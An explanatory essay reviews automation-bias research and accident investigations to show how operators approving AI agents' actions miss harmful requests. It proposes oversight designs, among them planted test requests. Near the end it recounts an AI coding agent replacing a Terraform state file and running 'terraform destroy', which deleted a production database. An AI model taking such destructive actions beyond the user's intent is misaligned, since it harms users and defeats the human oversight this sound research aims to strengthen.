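In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students with an automated aid gave more correct answers overall than students without one, but they did worse on the events that the aid got wrong. Missing an event because the aid is silent is called an omission error, and following its wrong advice is a commission error. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. The paper says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the difference as a warning about cockpit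 design, but both are right only about the events that the aid got wrong.

Which group did better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The aid added about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about 6 on events where it failed. If a mistake on one of those failures does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students were better off without the aid. If all mistakes were equally harmful and the error rates stayed the same, students would do better without the aid once it failed on about 20% of events. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments in 2007 and put the corresponding limit at about 30%.

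On average, the aided students underestimated the aid. They thought it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. This suggests that warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" may not help much, since the students already believed the aid could be wrong and still followed its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the events made more errors of both kinds.

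At an approval step, a commission error is approving a harmful action because the agent proposed it. An omission error is overlooking a harmful action because the permission rules let it through without a prompt. The students could have avoided every commission error by glancing at an always-correct gauge on another part of the screen. Approvals are harder in that respect because an operator has no such gauge. But the students were steering continuously and had only about ten seconds to respond to a gauge, while an operator can usually stop and investigate.

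Skitka's group then tried several remedies with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Some had to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced either kind of error, nor did having a partner. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.6 out of 6 compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

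These results suggest that adding "Please review carefully" to a prompt will achieve little. The finding about pairs is harder to apply because the partner watched the same screen as the pilot and also had to solve multiplication problems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires separate verification by two people in biometric identification, which could work better if each person examines the evidence. A second reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of the branch deletion would be in much the same position as Skitka's co-pilots.

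### Misses when harm is rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that rarity alone can make people miss things. Their volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task that resembled screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner as tools became rarer.

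Later experiments indicated that people at low prevalence could still tell targets from other objects, but demanded stronger evidence before reporting one. A small model shows why. Suppose that each request gives the operator an impression of danger, which varies from one request to the next. On a common scale, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average d, and both vary around their average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The operator rejects everything above some cutoff. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is:

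cutoff = d ÷ 2 + ln(R) ÷ d

R = (share harmless × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (share harmful × cost of a miss)

With d = 2, the same operator should behave very differently in different circumstances:

| Harmful requests | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in 1,000 | Equal | 16% | 16% |
| 5 in 1,000 | Equal | 95% | 0.01% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 300 times as high | 11% | 21% |

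To minimize mistakes, an operator should approve almost everything, and will miss 95% of the harmful requests. If a miss wastes 600 minutes and a false alarm wastes 2, as in the earlier example, the same operator should reject about a fifth of all requests to minimize wasted time. Few users would tolerate that many rejections, and everyday feedback will push the operator to approve more because it exposes false alarms sooner than misses.

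Some misses may come from pressing a button too soon. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that people searching for rare targets missed far fewer if they could correct their previous answer. They had got into the rhythm of pressing "no target" and sometimes noticed the target just after they pressed it. A few seconds' delay with a cancel button would give an operator the same chance to correct a mistake, with very little downside. However, Wolfe and colleagues found that allowing corrections did not remove the effect of target rarity in a search of more realistic X-ray images, so a cancel button would probably prevent only some misses.

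Feedback can move the cutoff. In 2012 Jeremy Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed targets. The participants then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, as the model predicts. Deceiving operators would hardly be acceptable for long, but honest feedback can also help. Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice in which half of the images contained targets and every answer received feedback. People then kept a better cutoff when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

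That method has also worked outside the usual student sample. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported testing 125 American airport screeners on simulated bags at the end of their training. Screeners missed a larger share of threats when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did. After a burst of frequent threats with feedback, they did better on rare threats than they had before. The experiment covered a single test, so it doesn't establish how often screeners would need the practice.

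Airports also plant targets during ordinary work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was fictional. This raises the prevalence of targets, gives screeners feedback and lets the airport measure misses. A developer could similarly plant harmful approval requests, provided that the agent never carried them out. For an operator with 200 requests a day, one of them harmful, three planted requests would raise the prevalence from 0.5% to about 2%. That may be too little, since Wolfe's volunteers still missed 16% of targets at a prevalence of 10%.

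Planted requests would also be harder to create than planted images, because a gun is a threat in anyone's bag, while whether deleting a branch is harmful depends on what the user meant and who else needs the branch. If all the planted requests were blatantly harmful, such as a command to erase the whole disk, operators might learn to catch those and still approve a harmful branch deletion.

### Alarms that are mostly false

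An approval system with few harmful requests resembles an alarm that usually sounds for no reason. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students perform a demanding task while responding to alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest tended to respond to all alarms or to none.

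Matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are true. A student who responds to a random quarter of them will miss three-quarters of the real emergencies. If 0.5% of approval requests were harmful, an operator using this strategy would study only one request in 200. Operators can do better by choosing the requests that look risky, but only if harmful requests look different from harmless ones.

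The students could ignore an alarm and carry on with their task, but the easy way for an operator to dismiss an approval prompt is to approve the action, which may allow the harm the prompt was meant to prevent. A developer could add a "not now" button that saves the request for later and lets the agent continue with other work, so that an operator who has no time to read the request can put it off without approving it.

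## Simulator studies with trained operators and drivers

Simulator studies put airline pilots, military operators, reactor crews or drivers into a close copy of the real task and introduce errors into it. Students in laboratory studies, by contrast, know little about the equipment and lose nothing by a wrong answer. Simulator samples are usually smaller, because a researcher who can recruit 144 students may get only nine airline pilots. Participants also know that they are in a simulator and probably suspect that something will go wrong, so they may catch more errors than they would on an ordinary working day.

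### Pilots who had to accept or reject a clearance

A clearance is an air traffic controller's permission to fly a particular route, height or speed. Controllers traditionally gave clearances by radio, and pilots typed the details into the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route. In the 1990s, American aviation authorities planned to send clearances as digital messages that a pilot could load into the computer by pressing a button or two. All the proposed systems required the pilot to authorise this first, which made each message an approval prompt.

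*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots could make informed decisions in this arrangement. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict that a pilot who understood the proposal would have refused or corrected.

Olson and Sarter (1999) describe the conflicts in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction badly. It may do more or less than the pilot expects, or do the job in an undesirable way.

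The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight management computers delete all the height restrictions stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the new runway is beside the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to follow those restrictions. Pilots often miss the deletion because they don't expect it and so don't check for it.

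The branch deletion is this type of error because the agent did more than the user wanted. An operator who checks whether the agent is deleting old branches will find that it is.

Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved away from scanning all their instruments and instead check particular readings to confirm what they expect, so they easily overlook an extra action that shows up elsewhere. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page that revealed an error still missed it among similar-looking numbers. Similarly, a log showing that an operator opened a file before approving a change to it would not show whether the operator noticed an error there.

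*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a doctoral thesis that appears to cover the same experiment, links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in the automation. Complacency can't be the whole explanation, because then pilots who distrusted the automation should have caught more. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current aircraft were the least likely to notice that the automation was behaving inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training but hadn't yet gained enough experience to replace it. With only thirty pilots, the experience groups were small, so this is only a hint that the riskiest users of an agent may be those who have just become comfortable with it.

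### How many bad clearances pilots caught

An earlier experiment, Hahn and Hansman's *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (1992), measured detection rates for a very similar task. It tested nine pilots from one airline, who had an average of more than 13,000 flying hours. Each was to fly ten simulated descents into airports in the north-eastern United States. Every descent included five new clearances, two of which were unacceptable. One sent the aircraft into a storm. The other contained a routing error, such as sending the aircraft to the start of a different runway's approach or naming a runway that doesn't exist at the destination.

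The pilots caught 80 of the 83 clearances into bad weather, but only 55% of the 52 unambiguous routing errors. Storms appeared on their display, but to spot a wrong runway they had to compare the clearance with a chart or with their knowledge of the airport. Hahn and Hansman add that controllers often have to manage traffic that a crew can't see, so there may be a good reason for a strange route.

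They had to exclude another 28 routing errors, in which the controller sent the aircraft away from its destination. Pilots routinely receive such instructions in busy airspace, and one said that crews flying into New York "expect anything", so nobody could say that accepting such an instruction was a mistake. Researchers who plant harmful requests among an agent's proposals will have the same difficulty showing that an approval was a mistake.

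Two in five clearances were bad, compared with 5 in 1,000 requests in the invented approval case. The airline pilots missed 45% of routing errors, and they might well have missed more in normal flying, where bad clearances are rarer, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

The way the clearance reached the pilot also made a difference:

| | Voice | Text | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
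| Bad clearances of any kind caught eventually | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| Clearances into bad weather caught at once | 56% | 52% | 100% |

In the graphic version, the proposed route appeared on the same map as the weather, so a pilot could see that it crossed a storm. The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the one in the second row is statistically reliable. A comparable display for a branch deletion would list all the team's branches, highlight those the command would remove, and mark the ones with unmerged work.

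The two cockpit experiments gave conflicting results on whether the computer should load the details automatically. In the experiment that Olson describes, pilots with automatic loading knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Hahn and Hansman's pilots caught 64% of routing errors when the computer loaded the route and 42% when they typed it in themselves. That difference could be due to chance, and the simulator's unfamiliar keyboard may have put pilots at a disadvantage when they typed.

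Typing makes a person handle each detail, but it also uses attention that could go to judging whether the route makes sense. Some software similarly has users type the name of whatever they are about to delete. The cockpit results don't show whether this would improve an operator's judgement or only take up their attention.

Adding a second person seems to help less than one might hope. Olson reports that the other crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have a similar picture of the situation. Skitka's student pairs also had poor results.

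In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was unimportant. A user with a deadline and a long list of minor requests to approve faces the same conditions.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared such arrangements in a simulation where people identified targets with the help of drones. People performed better, with less stress and a lower workload, when the drones proposed an identification for consent, or acted unless vetoed, than when people did most of the identifying themselves. Some participants disliked having only a veto, and one wrote that they would rather "confirm first before the drone does". People could still have missed most of the drones' mistakes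 while scoring better on average, as Skitka's aided students did.

### Missile operators and other experts

The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that an operator can send to a new target in mid-flight. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, built simulations of the operator's job. She describes a control station with two displays. One shows the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other helps the operator choose which missile to redirect and carries messages.

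Cummings found evidence of automation bias with this kind of interface. Operators' accuracy fell significantly when the computer recommended a wrong choice for them to approve. Cummings argues that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to disregard contradictory information or not look for it, and that short deadlines make this worse. This fits Olson and Sarter's results, since a pilot who isn't looking for a contradiction has to rely on the display to make it obvious.

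The researchers measured operators' awareness and workload by asking them questions in a chat window during the mission. Some operators became so absorbed in answering that they neglected the missiles. Approval requests also arrive as messages that need a reply, and an operator may start to treat answering them as the main job.

In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the times the automation silently failed to carry out an instruction. When they received a false message that an engine was on fire, they shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. An operator's account of why they approved an AI agent's request may therefore include checks that never took place.

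Experts can also follow a recommendation that leaves something out. Olson cites a study in which pilots used a computer to plan routes around bad weather. They often accepted risky routes when the computer had not accounted for where the storm was heading. These routes looked safe in the current weather, so the pilots needed to predict the storm's movement, which is the third level of situation awareness. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

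Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots in their study that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids are particularly prone to ethical problems involving accountability. A line in the approval prompt reminding operators that they are responsible would probably have little effect on operators who don't already feel responsible.

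Extra time does not remove the bias either. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people judged whether pairs of faces matched, then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% under low time pressure and by about 45% under medium and high pressure. The difference between pressure levels was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition. But even with the most time, most participants did not overrule those errors.

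### Time to react and time to understand

Drivers of automated cars have to take over the work, whereas an operator at an approval prompt is asked to let the machine continue. But researchers have closely measured both how soon drivers act and how soon they know what is around them.

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers who took back control from an automated car. On average, drivers responded about 2.7 seconds after the warning or the event that called for action. They took longer if they had been holding a phone or tablet, or looking at something other than the road. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Response times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a designer who allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time to respond.

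People who react faster under pressure don't necessarily understand the situation faster. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner, but their decisions and driving were generally worse.

In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured understanding directly. They showed 34 people animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road as seen from the driver's seat. After each video, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their placement of the cars improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds and then levelled off, while their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

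Siby Samuel and colleagues found in 2016 that drivers needed about eight seconds after a handover to anticipate hidden hazards as well as drivers who had been in control throughout. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again.

| What the driver can do | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Make a first response | About 2.7 seconds on average |
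| Place the surrounding cars | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Anticipate a hidden hazard | About 8 seconds |
| Judge the other cars' relative speeds | 20 seconds or more |
| Steer steadily | 35 to 40 seconds |

Clicking "approve" is like the first row, while judging what the action will do is closer to the middle three. An expert who recognised the command and a user who recognised only the button may both answer in three seconds, so a product that records only how soon users answer is measuring reaction time.

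Some people respond quickly even without a deadline. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, and reported in 2017 that they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The average time users take to approve a coding agent's actions could similarly hide the fact that some investigate and many don't.

The driving times don't transfer to approvals. A driver can judge other cars' speeds by watching the road for twenty seconds because their movement is visible, but a delete command doesn't show an operator who owns the branches. Lu's method would transfer, however. A researcher could give operators 5, 15, 60 or 180 seconds with a request and the usual tools, then hide everything and ask what the action would change and who would lose by it. The time at which the answers stop improving would be a measured value for the time required,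 which researchers otherwise have to assume in models of time pressure.

When AI acts too fast or takes too many actions for manual control, the National Academies committee does not expect people to intervene before an error occurs. People may only be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves.

### The nuclear simulator dispute

If automation leaves experts with a poorer understanding, they should cope worse when it fails. The 2014 meta-analysis found this pattern in laboratory experiments, where automation also improved routine performance. Supporters call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

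Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, looked for the predicted trade-off between higher automation and recovery among trained operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. They did not find it. In their 2019 publication, they concluded that the laboratory findings may not apply to complex work, where designers most want to use them.

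Their result is plausible because a control-room crew has written procedures, several people and many sources of information about the plant. These may keep the crew informed even when automation has taken over much of the work, whereas a student with a joystick has only a few gauges to rely on.

Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues, who had helped to establish the effect, replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They raised five objections:

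1. Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen an unsuitable form of automation.
2. They had no measure of routine performance, so they could not observe one side of the trade-off.
3. The operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack effect.
4. The method of assessing situation awareness was inappropriate.
5. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

The last objection applies to most simulator studies. Suppose crews fail to recover from 20% of breakdowns with little automation and 40% with a lot. If ten crews each face one breakdown in each condition, we would expect two failures with little automation and four with a lot, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used 204 students, 102 in each of two conditions of a simulated air traffic control task, but few laboratories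 could recruit that many licensed reactor operators.

The objections weaken the case against the lumberjack effect, but they don't show that it occurs in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues presented them as reasons to temper Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion and do more research. Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that designers can't count on an effect to predict what will happen in a particular workplace if it appears only with the right automation, the right measures and a large sample.

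The dispute leaves it uncertain whether delegating more work to an agent makes a skilled person worse at recovering from its failures, and whether ordinary users would be protected even if reactor crews are. A programmer working alone has no crew and usually no written procedure for deciding on a request, so good results from a control room would offer limited reassurance. The misses in Olson and Sarter's experiment are more directly relevant to approvals, because those pilots faced a plausible proposal from automation that was still working.

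### Showing operators the automation's reasoning

Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback, and an obvious remedy is greater transparency, including about the automation's reasons. In a 2024 *Human Factors* paper, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. They found promising effects on operators' situation awareness and performance, without added mental workload, both when operators responded to an automated agent's proposals and when they supervised agents.

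A broader review, also from 2024, was less encouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, many of them on decisions where the AI gave advice. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence made no significant difference. The two reviews do not directly conflict. Many transparency experiments show an operator facts about the task that the operator can check, such as which constraints a plan satisfies, while an explanation of why an AI gave an answer may only make the answer more persuasive.

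*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) tested how information about the state of the world affected people's agreement with a simulated mission computer that was right 60% of the time. Without the information, participants tended to agree with the computer 60% to 75% of the time. With it, they tended to agree 55% to 70% of the time, which is closer to the computer's accuracy. But overall agreement is a weak measure, because someone who agreed at random 60% of the time would match the ideal rate while still accepting 60% of the bad advice. The study therefore also sets separate ideals of always agreeing when the computer is right and never agreeing when it is wrong.

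Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, studied pilots landing on closely spaced parallel runways with a collision warning system. Pilots agreed with its commands significantly more often when their display was consistent with the way the system reached its decisions. This agreement is valuable when the system is right, but if the system has missed something, a display built on the same reasoning will probably miss it too. An agent's explanation has the same weakness, so the operator needs at least some information from another source, such as git itself.

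Workload ratings don't measure the time it takes to read an explanation. People read English silently at about 240 words a minute, so 60 words of reasoning would take about 15 seconds. For an operator with 200 requests a day, that comes to 50 minutes. But saving time can have drawbacks. Hahn and Hansman describe an earlier experiment with six pilots in which automatic loading and not having to read clearances back to the controller significantly reduced the time per clearance. These changes may also have made errors harder to catch, but the sample was too small to be sure.

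Better information does not always slow decisions. Hahn and Hansman's map let pilots recognise every bad-weather clearance immediately, because it replaced a mental comparison with a visible one. Some pilots complained, however, that they had to search several displays for other details, such as height restrictions. Displays for reviewing AI agents' actions may save time in a similar way. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, reviewers decided faster with a view organised around an action's consequences than with a log containing the same evidence.

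## What accident investigations show about time to decide

Unlike researchers who use simulators, accident investigators study people who were doing their real jobs. They often have recordings that show what the machine displayed and how many seconds the operators had to decide.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs what followed, largely from the ship's data tapes.

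| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The radar detects the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and a crew member labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | An operator sees a military identification code and reports an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand in reply |
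| 06:52 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles and the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | At about 15 miles, a crew member starts reporting that it is descending; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, still climbing |

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft correctly throughout, but people had to decide what kind of aircraft it was. The false identification probably came from the airport. An operator's equipment stayed set to receive replies from there for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so it could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

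The captain's large screens couldn't display altitude, so he relied on what people told him. His air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but passed on the spoken reports of a descent without checking the console, later explaining that he "had no reason to doubt them."

The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, while also directing the fight with the gunboats, and had less than a minute to make the final decision. Lack of time is only part of the explanation, because the adviser could have read the altitude in a second or two. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already sure of the situation unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

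Even with a second-by-second record, senior officers could not establish why the captain fired, and they disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, since the aircraft kept approaching and did not answer warnings.

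### One minute to doubt a classification

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system classified them as enemy missiles.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

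The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how little information the Patriot crew had. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot software's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that an aircraft in an ordinary descent could meet them.

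The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, two batteries reported a US Navy F/A-18 as an incoming Iraqi missile, and the jet was shot down, killing the pilot. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that the command centre believed it had to launch quickly, and that soldiers violated the launch procedures. Two batteries with the same software can easily make the same mistake, though the second battery's report may have looked like confirmation.

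The army's human-factors researchers also reviewed both cases. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that the system tended to misclassify targets, but that operators' training never covered this. Operators couldn't be expected to doubt the system because of failures they hadn't been told about. The army's own inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills", and Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the army had taught them.

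### The response Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'* records. In both crashes, a faulty sensor made an automatic function called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did this without the pilots' approval, and their manuals didn't describe it. Pilots could counteract each movement with a switch on the control column, or cut off the electric motor that MCAS used.

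In the 2018 Lion Air crash, the crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times but never cut off the motor it used. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut it off, about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, according to Ethiopia's preliminary report. By then the aircraft was badly out of balance and flying fast, and the crew couldn't correct it by hand. They appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off.

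When Boeing assessed how dangerous a failure of MCAS would be, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. In the accidents, the pilots also had to deal with a control column shaking to warn of a stall and with other alerts. The NTSB added that the aviation regulator's guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without giving clear direction on multiple alerts.

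In 2020 a US House of Representatives committee reported that official guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the NTSB's report did not analyse what the accident pilots did (AVweb, *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*). The NTSB report therefore supports a criticism of Boeing's assumption, but not a general figure for how quickly pilots understand a failure. One of its recommendations is that the regulator develop robust methods for validating such assumptions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

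### How far the pattern holds

The investigations support only parts of the claim that, in all these accidents, designers allowed too little time, the evidence was confusing, and operators could refuse only in theory.

| | Time | Evidence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Limited by the aircraft's approach and the range of weapons | Conflicting, with the correct altitude within reach | Real; the captain had already held fire once |
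| Patriot and the Tornado | Limited by the approach of the supposed missile | Scarce, with almost nothing to contradict the system | Formal, but training discouraged its use |
| 737 MAX | Limited by the aircraft's movement; Boeing assumed a prompt response | Several warnings at once | A cut-off switch, which didn't undo earlier movements |

The 737 MAX case is the only one in which investigators traced the problem to a manufacturer's assumption about how people would respond. Boeing had at least written the assumption down, so others could check it against what crews did. A developer could likewise write down what it expects an operator to notice in an approval prompt and how long that should take, then test those expectations while the operator is busy with other work.

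More time would also have affected each accident differently. The Patriot crew would probably have received a corrected classification if they had waited. The captain of the *Vincennes* did wait, and during the extra minute he received a false report that the aircraft was descending. In the 737 MAX, delay allowed MCAS to push the aircraft further out of balance. The information in an approval prompt usually doesn't improve while the agent waits, so extra time helps the operator only if they use it to look something up.

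### A deleted database

Detailed first-hand accounts of people approving an AI agent's harmful action are scarce. The closest well-documented case, from 26 February 2026, involved no formal approval prompt. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code deleted the database behind his online courses, which held two and a half years of students' work.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record, called a state file, of what it manages. He had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed that the list of new resources was too long and stopped the agent. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says that he expected five or six new resources and the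 agent proposed about a hundred.

Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over an archive from the old laptop, and didn't notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the one that described the live system. The agent said it would run `terraform destroy` because that would be cleaner than deleting resources individually. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue, believing the command would remove only the duplicates. The command removed the live database and the backups he could see. Amazon, which hosted the database, had kept a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

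Grigorev had turned off the agent's permission prompts, so his supervision was closer to management by exception than to management by consent. His two accounts, both from memory, differ on how the agent put its proposal. His response sounds more like an approval in the interview, where the agent suggested the command, than in the article, where the agent announced it.

Time pressure doesn't explain the mistake. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and neither account suggests that he had only seconds to answer. He caught the earlier problem when he saw an implausible number of resources, but missed the later one after seeing a sensible reason for a familiar command. By default, `terraform destroy` lists what it will delete and asks the user to type "yes", but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. Reading a list that included the live database might have alerted him.

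### Hindsight and missing successes

People who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the result was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of past events, some with an ending and some without. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than those who didn't. Anyone who reads the *Vincennes* timeline today will notice the officer who suggested the aircraft was an airliner, but at the time that was one remark among many in a noisy room.

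Knowing the outcome can also affect what witnesses remember. One crew member remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet before the missiles hit, but the tapes show that it passed that altitude 33 seconds after impact, while falling into the sea. Grigorev's account may contain similar errors that only a log could expose.

An investigator reviewing an approval that led to harm could reduce hindsight bias by mixing the request with similar harmless ones and showing them all to people who don't know what happened. If most of them approved the harmful request, it would be hard to justify blaming the original operator for carelessness.

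Accident reports are also prone to the circular reasoning that Flach warned about. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, objects that researchers count cases of "loss of situation awareness" and treat them as causes, and that practitioners are then accused of it in inquiries and courts. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American fighters and destroyed one. Navy investigators wrote that its captain "had low situational awareness", according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). That finding would be circular if it rested on the firing alone, but the investigators also cited rushed training and failed equipment, which can be verified separately. In the *Vincennes* case, the tapes show that the crew's reports of a descent were false, regardless of what the captain did next.

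The hardest problem to fix is that investigators study failures, so they don't count the errors that operators caught. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in 2003, of which two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) counts 41,000 coalition flights and estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which makes the same two errors look extremely rare. Neither figure is the rate at which operators missed the system's mistakes. Investigators would have had the same two accidents to study whether Patriot had misclassified three friendly aircraft as missiles and crews had stopped one attack, or it had misclassified 200 and crews had stopped 198, but crews would have missed 67% of the errors in the first case and 1% in the second.

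Cases in which people catch a problem in time are sometimes recorded by chance. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, with an extra pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely. Investigators examined that flight closely because the next one crashed. Grigorev's success in stopping the hundred resources is public for much the same reason.

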